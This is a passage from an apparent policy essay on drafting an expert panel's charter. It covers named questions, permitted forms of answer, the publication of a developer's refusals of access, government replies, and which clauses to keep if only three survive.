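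The refusal affects only the answer on noticing, so the panel still reports separately on stopping. A member who thinks the privacy objection was reasonable can explain why in a dissent. The government then has 30 days to reply. It might require the developer to hand over the records, if the law allows, or delay a contract until the developer does so. It might also decide that it does not need an answer, but it would have to publish its reasons.

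### If only three clauses survive

A drafter who can get only three clauses accepted should keep the named questions, the permitted forms of answer, and the part of the access clause that requires the panel to publish refusals. Naming the questions stops the panel from silently dropping a difficult one. The permitted forms of answer let the panel say it can't answer, so nobody can push it into a reassuring guess. Publishing refusals lets readers see whether the obstacle was the science or the developer.

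Publishing refusals of access is more useful than having a broad right of access without publishing them. Even a panel with wide access can be refused a crucial file, and readers wouldn't know unless the refusal was published. If a panel with narrow access lists what it could not see, it will reach fewer conclusions, but readers will know how far to trust them. Companies may also find this easier to accept, since they would only have to disclose that they withheld something, not what it contained.

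The duty to respond is the hardest to give up, because without it the government can ignore a report. But if the panel publishes an answer, legislators, journalists and courts can still press a minister about it. A prompt official reply to a report that avoided the question would be worth very little. Self-referral matters less if the named questions are good ones, and members who disagree with a report can resign and explain why.

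The biggest weakness of this choice is that the government could later delete a named question if the charter lacks the amendment clause. The charter should therefore at least be public, so that anyone can compare its versions, as reporters and health-policy researchers did with the American vaccine committee's charter in 2026.
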